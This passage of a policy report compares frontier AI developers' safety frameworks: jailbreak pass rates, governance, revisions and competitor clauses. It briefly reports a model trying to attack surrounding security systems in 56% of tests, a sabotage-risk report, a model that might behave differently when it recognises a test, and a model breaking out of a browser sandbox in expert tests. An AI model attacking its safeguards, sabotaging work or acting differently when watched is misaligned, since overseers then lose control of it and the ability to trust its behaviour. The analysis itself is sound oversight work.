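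For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's current policy recommends that developers across the industry have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", one of the higher levels on the scale. Anthropic itself commits to completing ambitious research projects on security, but it could finish all of them without reaching that level.

OpenAI's clause on misuse, which scored highest, requires safeguards that aim to resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use and limit some abilities to vetted users. The version of Meta's framework that was scored aimed to reduce risk to "moderate levels", which it did not define. Stelling and colleagues found no measurable safeguard threshold for deployment in any framework, such as a maximum rate at which jailbreaks may succeed.

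xAI is a partial exception. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute records that its August 2025 framework set a limit of fewer than one answer for every 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This is a number that xAI could exceed, so a tester could check it. However, xAI did not link it to any capability threshold or particular safeguard, so the limit would have stayed the same however dangerous the model became. xAI also set a limit for dishonesty of less than one in two on a test called MASK. A model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass, so a measurable limit can also be a very lenient one.

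Newer commitments are more specific, though they still do not limit how often misuse may succeed. Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which a tester could check by attacking the old and new filters in the same way. If an alert from OpenAI's internal monitoring suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An auditor could check this by comparing the times of the alerts and pauses. But OpenAI announced the rule in a blog post, so a buyer should ask whether OpenAI will add it to the framework.

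Safeguards against a model acting harmfully by itself are the least developed, with a median score of 6%. Eight developers set no threshold for how well these safeguards should work. OpenAI scored highest because it listed properties that would make a model safe, such as being unable to carry out harmful tasks on its own, but it did not say what test result would show that a model has them.

### How many tests "below 1%" requires

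Suppose a developer promises that harmful requests will "rarely" get past its safeguards. If testers succeed in 3 attempts out of 100, the developer and a critic can disagree about whether 3% is rare. A promise to keep the rate below 1% would settle the argument, provided the developer runs enough tests.

Testers can never prove that the rate is exactly zero, but they can put an upper limit on it. Let p be the true rate at which harmful requests succeed. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all fail to get through is:

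(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%. When p is small, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no successes in 300 tests, the bound is about 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 tests would produce no successes at most about one time in 20.

One success in 300 tests raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, so the developer could no longer claim with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%. It could fix the weakness and try again, but it would need about 300 new tests, because the old results came from the system before the fix.

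The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and represent the requests the system will face. Three hundred versions of one trick are closer to one test than to 300 independent ones. Real attackers violate both assumptions. They learn from each refusal, so later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones. They also share what they learn, so a jailbreak unknown during testing can spread within hours, and attackers will then use it for most of their requests. A success rate measured before the discovery is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

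Repeated attempts are a problem even if attackers learn nothing from them. For each limit, the table shows how many tests a developer would need to run without a successful attack, and the chance that an attacker would get through at least once in 100 independent attempts if the true success rate were exactly at the limit.

| Limit on successful requests | Clean tests needed | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts |
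| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60 | 99% |
| 1% | 300 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1% |

A developer that sets a limit of "below 1%" therefore has to specify 1% of what. In the earlier example, each group of attackers had a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. To maintain that limit when a group can make 100 attempts, the developer must keep the success rate for each attempt to about 0.01%, or detect and block the group long before its hundredth attempt.

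Astra's results show how a pass mark would help. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's own refusals at least once. The real risk is lower, because OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring, and most customers would never try the deliberate attacks in its tests. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards as a whole "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But it gave no pass mark for the test, so a reader cannot tell whether a score of 85% would have delayed the release.

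OpenAI also tested whether models would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests. With no attempts in 50 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, but with none in 1,000 it could be at most 0.3%. Even then, a model that could recognise a test might behave differently outside it.

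A clean run of 300 is therefore a minimum. Safeguards that fail it are not good enough, and even if they pass, the developer still needs skilled attackers to look for methods outside the test set. It can measure that work by recording how many hours the attackers spend without success or how quickly staff block a new jailbreak. Anthropic aims for its own testers to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It warns that it cannot make guarantees about "continually adaptive attackers".

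### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

Passing a safeguard threshold is little evidence of safety if the developer chose the wrong threshold. A developer can defend its choice with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The developer might argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

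Google DeepMind scored highest for justifying its pairs, with 50%, while nine developers scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind reasons, for example, that someone who stole a model capable of speeding up AI research could use it to build more powerful models, so it recommends much stronger security. This explains why protection should increase, but it does not show that the recommended level keeps the risk within a tolerance. Stelling and colleagues also found no proof in any framework that the planned safeguards would reach their own thresholds.

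Developers have changed more on this point than on most others. Anthropic now bases its recommendations on a "strong argument" that a particular harm will not become significantly more likely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An argument can take account of evidence that a single test score would miss. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. If the developer also judges the argument, a buyer needs to see the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

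### What a stopping commitment should specify

In the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Meta said that it "will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The researchers gave both developers 50% for their policies on stopping, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. A buyer should treat Meta's clause as stronger, because Meta could not have continued development once the conditions were met without breaking its promise, whereas xAI could have kept its promise without shutting anything down.

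One weakness of Meta's clause was that a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta might not have had to stop if another available model could already do the same. Anthropic has since withdrawn its pause commitment, and the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened theirs.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. When it had to respond to such capabilities in Astra, OpenAI decided activity by activity what to pause. It reported on 18 August that some training and testing of Astra met the new security requirements and continued, while a significant number of other activities were still on hold.

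OpenAI's most dramatic step, a two-week pause in some frontier training, came after the Hugging Face incident, not after a model crossed a threshold. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. These measures were a real burden. OpenAI estimates that the extra monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. But the company set the conditions for restarting after it had stopped. A stronger commitment would state in advance which activities must stop, whether the developer would also withdraw models already in use, and what evidence would allow work to resume.

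### Whether the science is too young for numbers

Developers have a serious reason for avoiding numerical commitments. In a passage that METR reproduces, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as offering flexibility while understanding of AI risk is still "nascent and evolving". Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, but admitted the assessment was "more subjective than we would like".

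A threshold based on a poorly chosen score can also be worse than an honest description of the capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Once a model gets every question right, the test can't measure any further capability. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material during training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. A framework that had tied its threshold to an ExploitBench score would soon have needed a new threshold.

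A threshold can be observable without being numerical. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity doesn't specify how many well-defended systems a model must be able to attack. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account. Another expert could repeat those tests and see whether the attacks worked, but it is much harder to check whether a model provides "meaningful uplift".

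Uncertainty is also a reason to act earlier. A developer that cannot measure capability precisely can require safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI did this with Astra on 7 August, 25 days before it concluded that the model was Critical. Google DeepMind says it applies some protections before a model reaches its thresholds. Such safety margins are hard to size. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale, but in 2024 it acknowledged that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. A developer in that position can still test more often and treat an unclear result as a crossed threshold.

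Other developers' frameworks are evidence that developers could commit to more now. Naver has a testing schedule, G42 describes the attackers its security should withstand, and Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms. None of these required a scientific breakthrough. A buyer can ask a larger developer why its framework omits any of them, though it might have good reasons.

The objection is most convincing for the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate reliably, so a buyer could reasonably accept a rough range with the assumptions behind it. The objection is least convincing for safeguards against misuse, because developers already measure them. OpenAI measured Astra's refusal rate on a set of jailbreak requests to a tenth of a percentage point, and could have published the minimum acceptable rate before running the tests. A fixed pass mark might tempt a developer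 to train its model to handle those particular requests, but an outside laboratory could keep the requests secret and replace them for each new model.

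## Judging authority and revision: who decides, who can overrule, and how the text changes

Suppose a developer takes that advice and promises to keep successful jailbreaks below 1% of attempts. An outside laboratory, using secret requests, measures 2%, and a rival plans to launch a similar model in ten days. If the chief executive can accept the extra risk, the developer can release the model by either fixing the safeguards or persuading the chief executive, so the 1% limit has very little effect on the decision.

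A chief executive in this position has strong reasons to go ahead, because customers, investors and staff will notice a delay within days but won't see any cyberattack it prevented. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from the people who decide whether to take it, which helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. OpenAI's framework, as they quote it, makes the company's leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks".

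The executives who decide whether to launch a model may know it and its uses better than anyone, but they also have a stake in the launch. A buyer should therefore check whether someone without that stake sees the evidence, can object on the record and can get the decision reversed.

### Who can say no

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. Microsoft delegates managing AI risks to designated senior executives, which earned it the top score for risk ownership. Google DeepMind's framework is much vaguer about who decides, and the Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

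An independent risk officer is harder to find. Banks distinguish a "first line" of staff who take risks from a "second line" who question them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has duties in both. The officer approves deployments and oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, but also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. Stelling and colleagues scored the position at 75%, noting that they could not tell which line it belonged to, and gave nine of the twelve developers zero.

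OpenAI has the strongest advisory group. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence on each model, judges how much risk remains after safeguards and recommends what to do. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's management makes the final decision. OpenAI scored 90% for having the group but only 50% for the group's ability to challenge management, because leadership can decide without the group's participation.

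G42 has a comparable committee, the Frontier AI Governance Board, whose members are managers: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. They receive detailed test results at least every six months. A buyer who sees "board" in a framework should check whether it means the company's directors.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision by management or require a different one. This is the clearest power to overrule executives in any of the five frameworks compared here. It would be most useful before a launch, because reversing a release later cannot undo what people have already done with the model.

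Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. They must approve it themselves only if a comparison with competitors' risks played a major role in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and they hold no shares in the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Replacing directors is a serious threat in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it would be of little use in the ten days before a launch.

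Internal auditors could check whether staff followed the framework and whether the safeguards worked. Microsoft scored highest here, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors examine the AI risks or only the paperwork.

Staff may be the first to learn that somebody has ignored a rule, so they need a safe way to report it. Anthropic lets them report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. The company promises not to retaliate, gives the board quarterly updates and does not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Microsoft also offers anonymity and protection from retaliation. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblowing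 policy but does not promise protection.

The table gives SaferAI's scores for these elements.

| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | G42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Power to challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 50% |
| Board oversight of risk | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
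| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 10% or 25% |
| Protected reporting by staff | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 75% | 10% or less |
| All governance criteria | 49% | 35% | 11% | 24% | 38% |

Stelling and colleagues give two different figures for G42's internal audit. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, but its governance rules have changed less since then than its other commitments. The main additions have given the Trust more power. It can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to appoint the reviewers.

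### Why governance has the widest gap

No developer in the table is strong on every element. Anthropic leads on the risk officer, G42 on the committee, OpenAI on the board's power and Microsoft on auditors. A framework that combined the best provisions would score 75% for governance, while the median developer scores 20%.

Stelling and colleagues offer three possible reasons why developers have not adopted the good governance practices that already exist in other industries. Frontier AI may need different practices from ordinary corporate governance, developers may not have carried their existing governance into their frameworks, or they may face different pressures to be specific. The second explanation fits Microsoft and Amazon well, since both are large companies with established governance functions but scored 24% and 22%.

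There may be a simpler reason too. Most improvements to a framework require money or researchers' time, but a committee that can block a release also takes some power from executives, who help write the framework. OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse decisions but includes no internal audit, while Microsoft's includes an internal audit but describes little or no role for the board. Both companies seem to have written down the structures they already had.

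Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. A developer can earn most of the marks for a committee by naming it and describing its job, but stating a credible probability of catastrophe takes a good deal of research. Google DeepMind's score also shows that wording matters a great deal. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils, and version 3.0 replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may still meet, but a buyer can no longer ask which of them approved a particular model.

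### Anthropic's policy from version 2.2 to version 3.4

Control over a single release is weaker if the same executives can rewrite the rule first. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, but the board could remove that requirement after only consulting the Trust.

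GovAI compared version 2.2 with version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, in detail, and Anthropic's own change log covers the four later amendments.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Changes up to version 3.4, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep risk acceptable | No general commitment to pause; delays only in certain situations that depend on competitors | 3.1 states that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
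| Security for more capable models | A higher standard, never clearly defined | About RAND SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry | None |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | One threshold, based on the old higher one | 3.1 and 3.4 redefine it |
| Argument that the model is safe | An "affirmative case" at the lower research threshold | A "strong argument", as a recommendation to the whole industry | None |
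| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed | None |
| Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some internal models | 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose redactions, and gives the full text to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |
| Outside review of reports | Expert input into assessments | Required for the most capable models if the public report has significant redactions | 3.2 lets the Trust request a review and approve the reviewers |

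The most important change is to Anthropic's starting point. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic therefore keeps the weaker safeguards if nobody knows what competitors are doing, whereas under the old policy it would have kept the strong ones.

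Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. It still commits to ASL-3, a set of measures against misuse and theft that it first activated in May 2025. The change applies to models more capable than those ASL-3 was designed for.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published its hesitant judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write the affirmative case. Two weeks later Anthropic removed both the threshold and the obligation. However, it had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, so it had voluntarily done some of the same analysis.

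Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly on safety. And one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, since RAND considers its top security level "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said more bluntly that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

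GovAI adds a fourth reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The GovAI researchers doubted that the company would ever have paused, and concluded that admitting this is better than retaining a promise nobody will honour.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to act on the old promise. But he argues that people had relied on that promise, and that breaking it makes future agreements between developers and governments harder. In a second post, he calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

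This verdict is slightly overstated, because Anthropic can still break its promises to publish Risk Reports on time, maintain its current protections and protect staff who report violations. It is more accurate for future models. The promise to pause was already conditional in version 2.2, where a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards because of competitors. But GovAI accepts that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct people who believed it was. A buyer who read only the summary of version 2.2 would have been misled.

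### Changes at xAI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds.

xAI also softened its other commitments. The draft committed the company to having outside experts attack its safeguards, but the final version said only that xAI "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. The draft also committed xAI to notifying law enforcement "immediately", while the final version said that it "may notify" them. Stelling and colleagues found no change log or explanation. Because the earlier version was a draft, xAI did not break a promise, but readers could not tell whether it had found the thresholds flawed or just inconvenient.

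Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. One threshold in version 2.0 described a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also previously said it "will" update its safety cases through further attacks on its models and new threat analysis. It now says it "may" do so if monitoring after release makes this necessary.

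Google DeepMind gives a general aim of balancing safety with innovation, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these particular changes. The company has also strengthened its framework elsewhere, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with adding coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and internal deployment. A buyer could accurately describe the framework as broader but less precise than before.

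OpenAI once promised not to release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also dropped an earlier version's commitment to a dedicated team effort to look for new kinds of risk. Experts disagreed about the update, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

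OpenAI is revising the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, after determining that Astra might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity and after the breach at Hugging Face. Both are understandable reasons for a revision. But OpenAI will be writing the new rules for models it is already training, so a buyer should check whether the new text drops any of the old requirements.

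Meta's old stopping clause applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Its 2026 framework covers models that would "substantially contribute" to one, which is a wider trigger because a model can contribute to a catastrophe that other models could also cause. Yet the Institute counts Meta among the companies that have weakened their pledges to pause, and reports that some of them made their commitments depend on competitors.

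Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to compare the old and new clauses directly. The changes in wording are easy to see for Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but Meta's case is less clear.

### The competitor clause

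Developers can make their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a deployment by how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The word "uniquely" in Meta's framework had a similar effect. OpenAI can relax its requirements after a rival's release, although according to AINews its safeguards must remain more protective than the industry norm.

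In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened this clause to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 competitors had become the main reason for the whole policy's structure.

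The case for such clauses starts from the fact that a developer that stops alone does not stop its rivals. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

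The argument relies on the predictions that the developer would lose its lead by stopping and that whoever took the lead would be less careful. The developer makes both predictions itself and has a stake in the answer. Two companies can each sincerely believe that the other is the careless one, in which case neither stops. GovAI also points out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have led others to act. Assuming that rivals will carry on regardless leaves out this benefit.

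Competitor clauses could lower standards across an industry. Suppose four developers each accept a 0.1% yearly chance that their model causes a catastrophe. One relaxes its safeguards and accepts 1%, and the other three, which have competitor clauses, follow one at a time. If the risks are independent, the total yearly risk rises from about 0.4% to about 4%.

| Developers that have relaxed their safeguards | Total yearly risk | Increase caused by the latest one |
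| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.4% | |
| One | 1.3% | 225% |
| Two | 2.2% | 69% |
| Three | 3.1% | 41% |
| Four | 4.0% | 29% |

Every developer adds the same 0.9 points, but each can argue that its contribution is proportionally smaller than the one before. The total risk ends up ten times as high. OpenAI's condition would slow this process, since a developer that must stay stricter than the norm could not go all the way to 1%, but would not stop it, because the norm keeps falling.

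However, the risks may not add up in this way. If criminals can already get the same help from one careless developer's model, they gain little when a second developer relaxes its filters. A competitor clause is therefore easiest to defend for misuse of models that are already widely available. It is much harder to defend for a model that might escape its developer's control, because one company's poor monitoring does not make another company's model safer. A buyer should check whether the clause covers all risks or only those for which a rival's model is a substitute.

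Anthropic currently commits to delaying development or deployment as needed in two situations, which is more specific than a general permission to lower its standards when rivals do. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon match them can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

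This leaves out the case of a close race in which at least one rival has poor safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic can't assess. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would still strongly consider pausing, but it does not promise to pause in a close race.

Anthropic attaches conditions to any decision that relies on competitors' risks. If it judges that AI systems such as its own pose high risk overall, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must publish what it knows about those rivals' capabilities and safeguards. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. Other developers could adopt these conditions without giving up their flexibility.

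A competitor clause can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, although it would not necessarily delay a release in the meantime. If several developers made that promise, one company's improvement could spread to the others in the same way as the relaxation in the table.

### Telling a justified revision from a retreat

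Developers should revise their frameworks, since a rule written for chatbots may make little sense for agents. Even weakening a rule can be justified. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that short deadlines made teams test often instead of testing well. A sceptic could object that the company doubled a deadline it had missed, but can at least examine the admission, both versions of the rule and the reason for the change.

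The easiest test to apply is how much notice a developer gives before it changes its framework. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it could give no notice. If a developer published changes 30 days in advance, its staff, customers and critics could object while the old rule still applied.

A change log should show exactly which words changed. Anthropic's public page offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, by far the largest revision. The policy's change log describes 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does better by including a section on every important change to the policy since the previous report.

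Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a good model for other developers. When the company completes or substantially changes one of its safety goals, it keeps the original wording, date and target on the page, so readers can check whether it made the goal easier. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of matching or beating its outside bug hunters at finding jailbreaks by January 2027. It reported reaching the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated attacks with the bug hunters' results from April to September.

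A vendor has to give reasons for each clause it changes. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pause commitment, but GovAI found no explanation for the removal of radiological and nuclear risks from the framework. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would be a respectable reason, but the company needed to state it.

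Outside review is the weakest point for all these developers. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers examine its Risk Reports and whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether a change to the policy was wise. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pausing, but Anthropic can ignore the advice. The process would be stronger if independent experts published an opinion on the change before a developer removed a threshold or made a duty optional.

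Until developers do this, a buyer can apply the old text to models released around the revision. Under xAI's draft thresholds, Grok 4 would have been too capable in cybersecurity for ordinary treatment. The buyer could also ask whether any Anthropic model released since February 2026 would have crossed the company's old threshold for AI research and, if so, where the company has published the equivalent of the affirmative case.

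## Why a framework that cannot be scored gives little assurance

A buyer can apply an old threshold to a new model only if the threshold is precise. Readers could tell that Grok 4 had exceeded the limits in xAI's draft framework because the draft was specific about hacking ability. If the draft had referred only to "significant" ability, xAI and its critics could have disagreed about whether Grok 4 exceeded the limits without either side being clearly wrong.

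### Presence, compliance and adequacy

A buyer can ask whether a clause contains a commitment (presence), whether the developer kept it (compliance), and whether keeping it would hold the risk at an acceptable level (adequacy). People may call a framework "scorable" when they can answer any one of these questions. But a clause can allow a clear answer to one and leave the others open, as four invented clauses show.

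| Clause | Is a commitment present? | Could outsiders tell whether the developer kept it? | Would keeping it be enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We may pause development if risks seem unacceptable." | Doubtful | No, because pausing and carrying on both fit the words | Nobody can say |
| "We will apply appropriate safeguards before release." | Yes | No, because the developer decides what is appropriate | It depends on the developer's judgement |
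| "We will run these 50 hacking tests before every release." | Yes | Yes, from the test logs | No, because the results do not have to change anything |
| "No model of ours will add more than one in a million to the yearly chance of a biological attack." | Yes | No, because nobody can measure so small a change | Probably |

The clause about hacking tests is the easiest to check, but it protects nobody by itself. The one-in-a-million clause would protect people very well, but a developer could break it without anyone, including the developer, finding out.

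Real clauses vary in the same way. The Preparedness Framework opens with a commitment by OpenAI to "safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems". The commitment is clearly present, and keeping it would be adequate almost by definition, but there is no agreed evidence that would show OpenAI had broken it. Stelling and colleagues report that Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months. Anyone with the evaluation dates could check whether Microsoft kept that promise, but six months may be too long for a model that improves quickly.

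In this report, a framework is scorable if informed outsiders with the relevant evidence would agree about presence and compliance. Adequacy also depends on facts about models and attackers, so experts may disagree about it even when the wording is clear. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, similarly want auditors both to verify a company's claims and to evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

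Even when a framework states clearly what would count as a breach, outsiders may have no way to check for one if the evidence stays inside the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

### Why a vague promise carries little information

The case against relying on such frameworks has two premises and a conclusion:

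1. A document gives assurance only if careless developers are less likely than careful ones to publish it, or more likely to get caught breaking it.
2. Vague, voluntary promises are cheap to make and hard to break visibly.
3. Publishing them therefore barely separates careful developers from careless ones.

The first premise comes from the theory of signalling, which deals with how one party can convince another of something the other party cannot observe directly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the theory to how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to overwhelm them. It defines a pledge as credible if the adversaries believe that the United States will honour it. Costly signals can help by conveying information or changing a state's incentives, and "foreclosure guarantees" make it difficult or impossible to go back on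 the pledge.

A sentence on an AI developer's website neither sends a costly signal nor comes close to a foreclosure guarantee. The developer could send a costly signal by paying an outside laboratory to test its models and letting the laboratory publish whatever it found. It could come close to a foreclosure guarantee by giving an independent body the power to veto releases, provided executives could not revoke that power.

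Other kinds of corporate reporting provide good evidence for the second premise. *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026), a working paper on what companies disclose about pollution, notes that managers can use vague language to reveal less. Outright false statements are relatively rare because they carry more legal risk. An AI developer has the same incentive to write "we apply appropriate safeguards", which is very hard to prove false.

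*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates frontier AI developers' voluntary commitments as failing on four of six governance measures and as having the weakest institutional design in its sample, partly because competition erodes them.

The argument that safety frameworks give little assurance depends more on their being vague than on their being voluntary. Anthropic's promise to pause was voluntary, but critics accused the company of breaking its word because they could point to the sentence it had removed. Breaking a precise promise can therefore hurt a company even when no law enforces it.

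The first premise also overlooks that writing a framework might make a careless developer more careful. The framework would then do some good, even if it didn't help distinguish careful developers from careless ones. There is some evidence on whether this happens inside companies.

### How far publication should change a buyer's mind

Suppose there are 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones, and a buyer cannot tell which kind it is dealing with. It starts with a 50% belief that its developer is careful. If 90% of the careful developers and 80% of the careless ones publish a vague framework, the belief rises to:

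90 ÷ (90 + 80) ≈ 53%

Now suppose instead that 60% of the careful developers and 10% of the careless ones would publish a specific framework and submit to an audit. For a developer that does so, the belief rises to:

60 ÷ (60 + 10) ≈ 86%

Bayes' rule gives the general result. The odds that the developer is careful, after the buyer sees the framework, are:

odds beforehand × (share of careful developers who publish ÷ share of careless developers who publish)

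The ratio in brackets is 1.125 for the vague framework and 6 for the specific one. The table applies both ratios to different buyers' starting beliefs and shows what each buyer should conclude if the developer does not publish.

| What the buyer finds | Starting belief 20% | Starting belief 50% | Starting belief 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A vague framework | 22% | 53% | 82% |
| Not even a vague framework | 11% | 33% | 67% |
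| A specific, audited framework | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| No specific, audited framework | 10% | 31% | 64% |

A buyer's 50% belief falls by 17 points if a developer publishes no framework, but rises by only three if it publishes a vague one. The buyer could reasonably count a missing framework against a developer without giving much credit for a vague one. If a law made every developer publish, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the buyer would learn nothing from publication itself, but could still learn something from the content.

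By the same arithmetic, a clean record is much stronger evidence that a developer is careful when careless developers are likely to be caught. If outsiders notice a broken promise in a given year at 1% of careful developers with vague frameworks and 2% of careless ones, a year without a scandal leaves the buyer's belief that the developer is careful at 53%. If audits of specific frameworks find a breach at 5% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones, a clean audit raises that belief from 86% to 93%.

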